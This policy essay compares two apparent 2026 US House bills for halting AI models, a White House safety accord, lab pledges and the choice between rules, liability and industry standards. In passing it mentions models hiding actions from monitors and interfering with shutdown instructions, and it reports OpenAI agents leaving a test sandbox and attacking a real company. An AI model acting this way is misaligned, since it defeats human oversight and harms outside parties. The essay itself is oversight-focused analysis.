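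Two bills in the U.S. House of Representatives would let the government stop a model. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July, and Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) the same week.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who could order a halt | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
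| When | After a "covered incident" has occurred | When a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Internal use of models | Not mentioned | Explicitly included |
| How long an order lasts | No limit stated | Up to 45 days, then 90 days at a time |
| Maximum fine for defying an order | $20 million a day | $10 million a day |

The sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". Under the bill, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, then determine that an incident has occurred, before using that power. The Secretary might be able to act before anyone is hurt, because covered incidents include a model hiding its actions from a monitor or interfering with an instruction to shut it down.

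The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". This could exclude the summer's hacking incidents, which all began in tests, although Lieu cited such hacks as a reason to pass the bill quickly (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). A lawyer could argue that OpenAI's agents were no longer in a structured test once they had left their sandbox and attacked a real company. The exclusion would be safer if it ended when a model reached real systems.

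Companies would also have to maintain the technical ability to stop a model and cut off users' access to it. The Secretary would have to consider requiring milder measures too, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities or moving work to an earlier version. A rule like this would be fairly close to a containment plan.

The FRONTIER Act concentrates on outside scrutiny. An auditor would check each year whether a large developer follows its own framework. For the very largest developers, a licensed "independent verification organisation" would also judge whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough. A lab that followed a weak framework could therefore pass the audit but should fail the verification.

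The verifier would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, much as Brundage and colleagues recommend for audits, and would also cover internal use. It would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months. The company would then have 14 days to explain how it would respond to any recommended corrections, and the verifier would have seven more days to say whether that response was adequate. The verifier would have to refer any imminent catastrophic risk it found to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The company would also have to publish a redacted version of each report.

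Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, considers this the most promising proposal so far. King likes that it keeps detailed technical standards out of law, so the checks can change as models improve. This is an advantage, since a law passed in 2025 might have relied heavily on models' written reasoning, which is becoming a less reliable guide.

But much depends on an office that the bill barely sets up, as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* argues. The bill introduces a new Under Secretary of Commerce in a list of definitions, and would give this official 180 days to write the rules for frameworks and verifiers. Companies would then have to hire a verifier within a year of the first suitable one getting its licence. Even if the bill passed tomorrow, the first verification might be about 18 months away.

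The FRONTIER Act would also bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on transparency, audits and incident reporting. That wording leaves it unclear whether states could still enforce SB 53 and the RAISE Act. If they couldn't, the labs might have fewer duties for about a year while the federal rules were developed.

Neither bill has become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors must reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

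### What the labs have promised

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of all five companies that Guidelight graded, along with the chipmaker Nvidia, signed a White House accord on AI safety. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, and ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
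2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same things.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people.

A company that took the second and third layers seriously would have to measure how much its monitors miss. The accord covers stopping a model in far less detail. It includes a promise that models will not hack, but doesn't specify how a company would block an attack or withdraw a model that had started one. On paper, at least, the accord has the same imbalance that Guidelight found.

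The accord is not a law, and it does not appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method, as Kumari points out in *US AI accord*. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the deal as "police yourselves". The commentator Karl Bode dismisses the accord as generic and unenforceable in *Trump's New 'AI Guardrails' Are Worthless Gibberish* (2026). Bode is right that no one can enforce it, but a public promise signed by a chief executive gives journalists, investors and employees something specific to ask about, such as who the outside auditor is.

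Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Some of what the accord describes predates it. OpenAI's board already had a safety committee, and METR had been studying Anthropic's internal data since August.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a standards body. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed it in July as a way to test the most powerful models before their public release, funded mostly by industry. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that it would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers. The comparison makes the plan look stronger than it is, because a federal agency supervises that authority and brokers can't simply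 opt out of it. The labs intend to go ahead without government oversight and hope to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Testing before release would also come too late for models that a lab already uses internally.

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a lab with access like that of its staff, would fill this gap better. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for labs to admit such teams and let them verify that safety practices are real. OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, which would require continuing outside assessment. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes both positions as signs that the labs want more accountability. Both are closer to support for an industry-wide rule than to a promise with a start date, though Anthropic has taken a step toward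 embedded evaluation by letting a METR researcher test its monitors from inside for several weeks.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without other tools, including measurement standards and mandatory corrections. The FRONTIER Act would supply some of these tools, but it leaves the new Under Secretary to write the rules on mandatory corrections.

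The labs' record on earlier pledges is a reason for caution. According to Axios, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that every graded lab except xAI had weakened or dropped a promise to pause. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts" and thought it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

The companies have an argument for changing course. A lab that pauses alone loses ground to rivals that may be less careful, and the world may be no safer for it. On 12 September Amodei called for everyone to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported him. OpenAI has also paused training twice since July, so a weaker pledge doesn't always mean weaker conduct. But these promises were meant for the moment when keeping them became difficult, and the labs revised them as that moment approached. They could easily do the same with the accord.

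### Rules, liability or industry standards?

This history is the best argument for binding rules. A law also applies to reluctant labs, so a careful lab doesn't have to worry that its competitors will skip the same precautions. This matters especially for Meta and xAI, whose low grades suggest that goodwill and public pressure have achieved less there. *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), an opinion article from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, argues that mandatory standards would still let companies innovate while making them accountable to their users.

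Opponents of detailed rules can reply that legislators write laws slowly and know less than the labs about controlling agents. A law that required a particular kind of monitor could keep labs paying for it long after it stopped working well. SB 53 avoids this danger by letting companies choose their own safeguards, but as a result it requires little of them.

Strict liability would avoid the problem by making a company pay for harm it causes even if it was not careless. Kahn compares it to the rule in many places that a tiger's owner must pay if the tiger hurts somebody, however good the cage was. Hugging Face would need to show only that OpenAI's agents did the damage, not that OpenAI's sandbox was badly built. The government also wouldn't have to choose between gates, circuit breakers and better monitors, because each lab would have a financial reason to find the cheapest combination that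 worked.

Strict liability depends on victims knowing whom to sue. Suppose an average attack does $10 million of damage and a $4 million safeguard would prevent it. A lab that always had to pay for the damage would buy the safeguard. If victims traced only one attack in four, the lab would expect to pay $2.5 million and might not buy it. Anthropic's incidents became known only because the company searched its own records, and strict liability could discourage such searches unless the law also required them.

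A large enough catastrophe could also cost more than any lab could pay. Kahn's article raises other worries, including that liability could curtail open-source AI and push AI companies into their customers' businesses. The open-source worry makes sense because a developer can't supervise a model that anyone can download.

Supporters of industry standards argue that the labs have the expertise, computing power and money to test models well, and can revise a standard in weeks. But the labs would be writing the standards they have to meet. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few companies deciding what they are. Gomez is not neutral, since Cohere competes with those companies and had the lowest score in SaferAI's assessment of written safety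 policies. The worry is still reasonable, because large labs could set requirements that only they can afford or that match what they already do.

The FRONTIER Act is a useful test of this worry because OpenAI supports it. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, so it would do little to crush small competitors. The verifiers would need a government licence and would have to show they were independent of the industry. But large labs would gain a single national rule in place of stricter ones that states might pass. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds, which would exempt more companies, but could not lower them to cover a smaller lab that turned out to be dangerous.

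Dividing the work between these approaches seems better than relying on any one of them. The labs are well placed to work out how to stage misbehaviour and measure what share of it a monitor catches, and a standards body could help them use the same methods. But somebody the lab can neither choose nor dismiss should decide whether its result is good enough.
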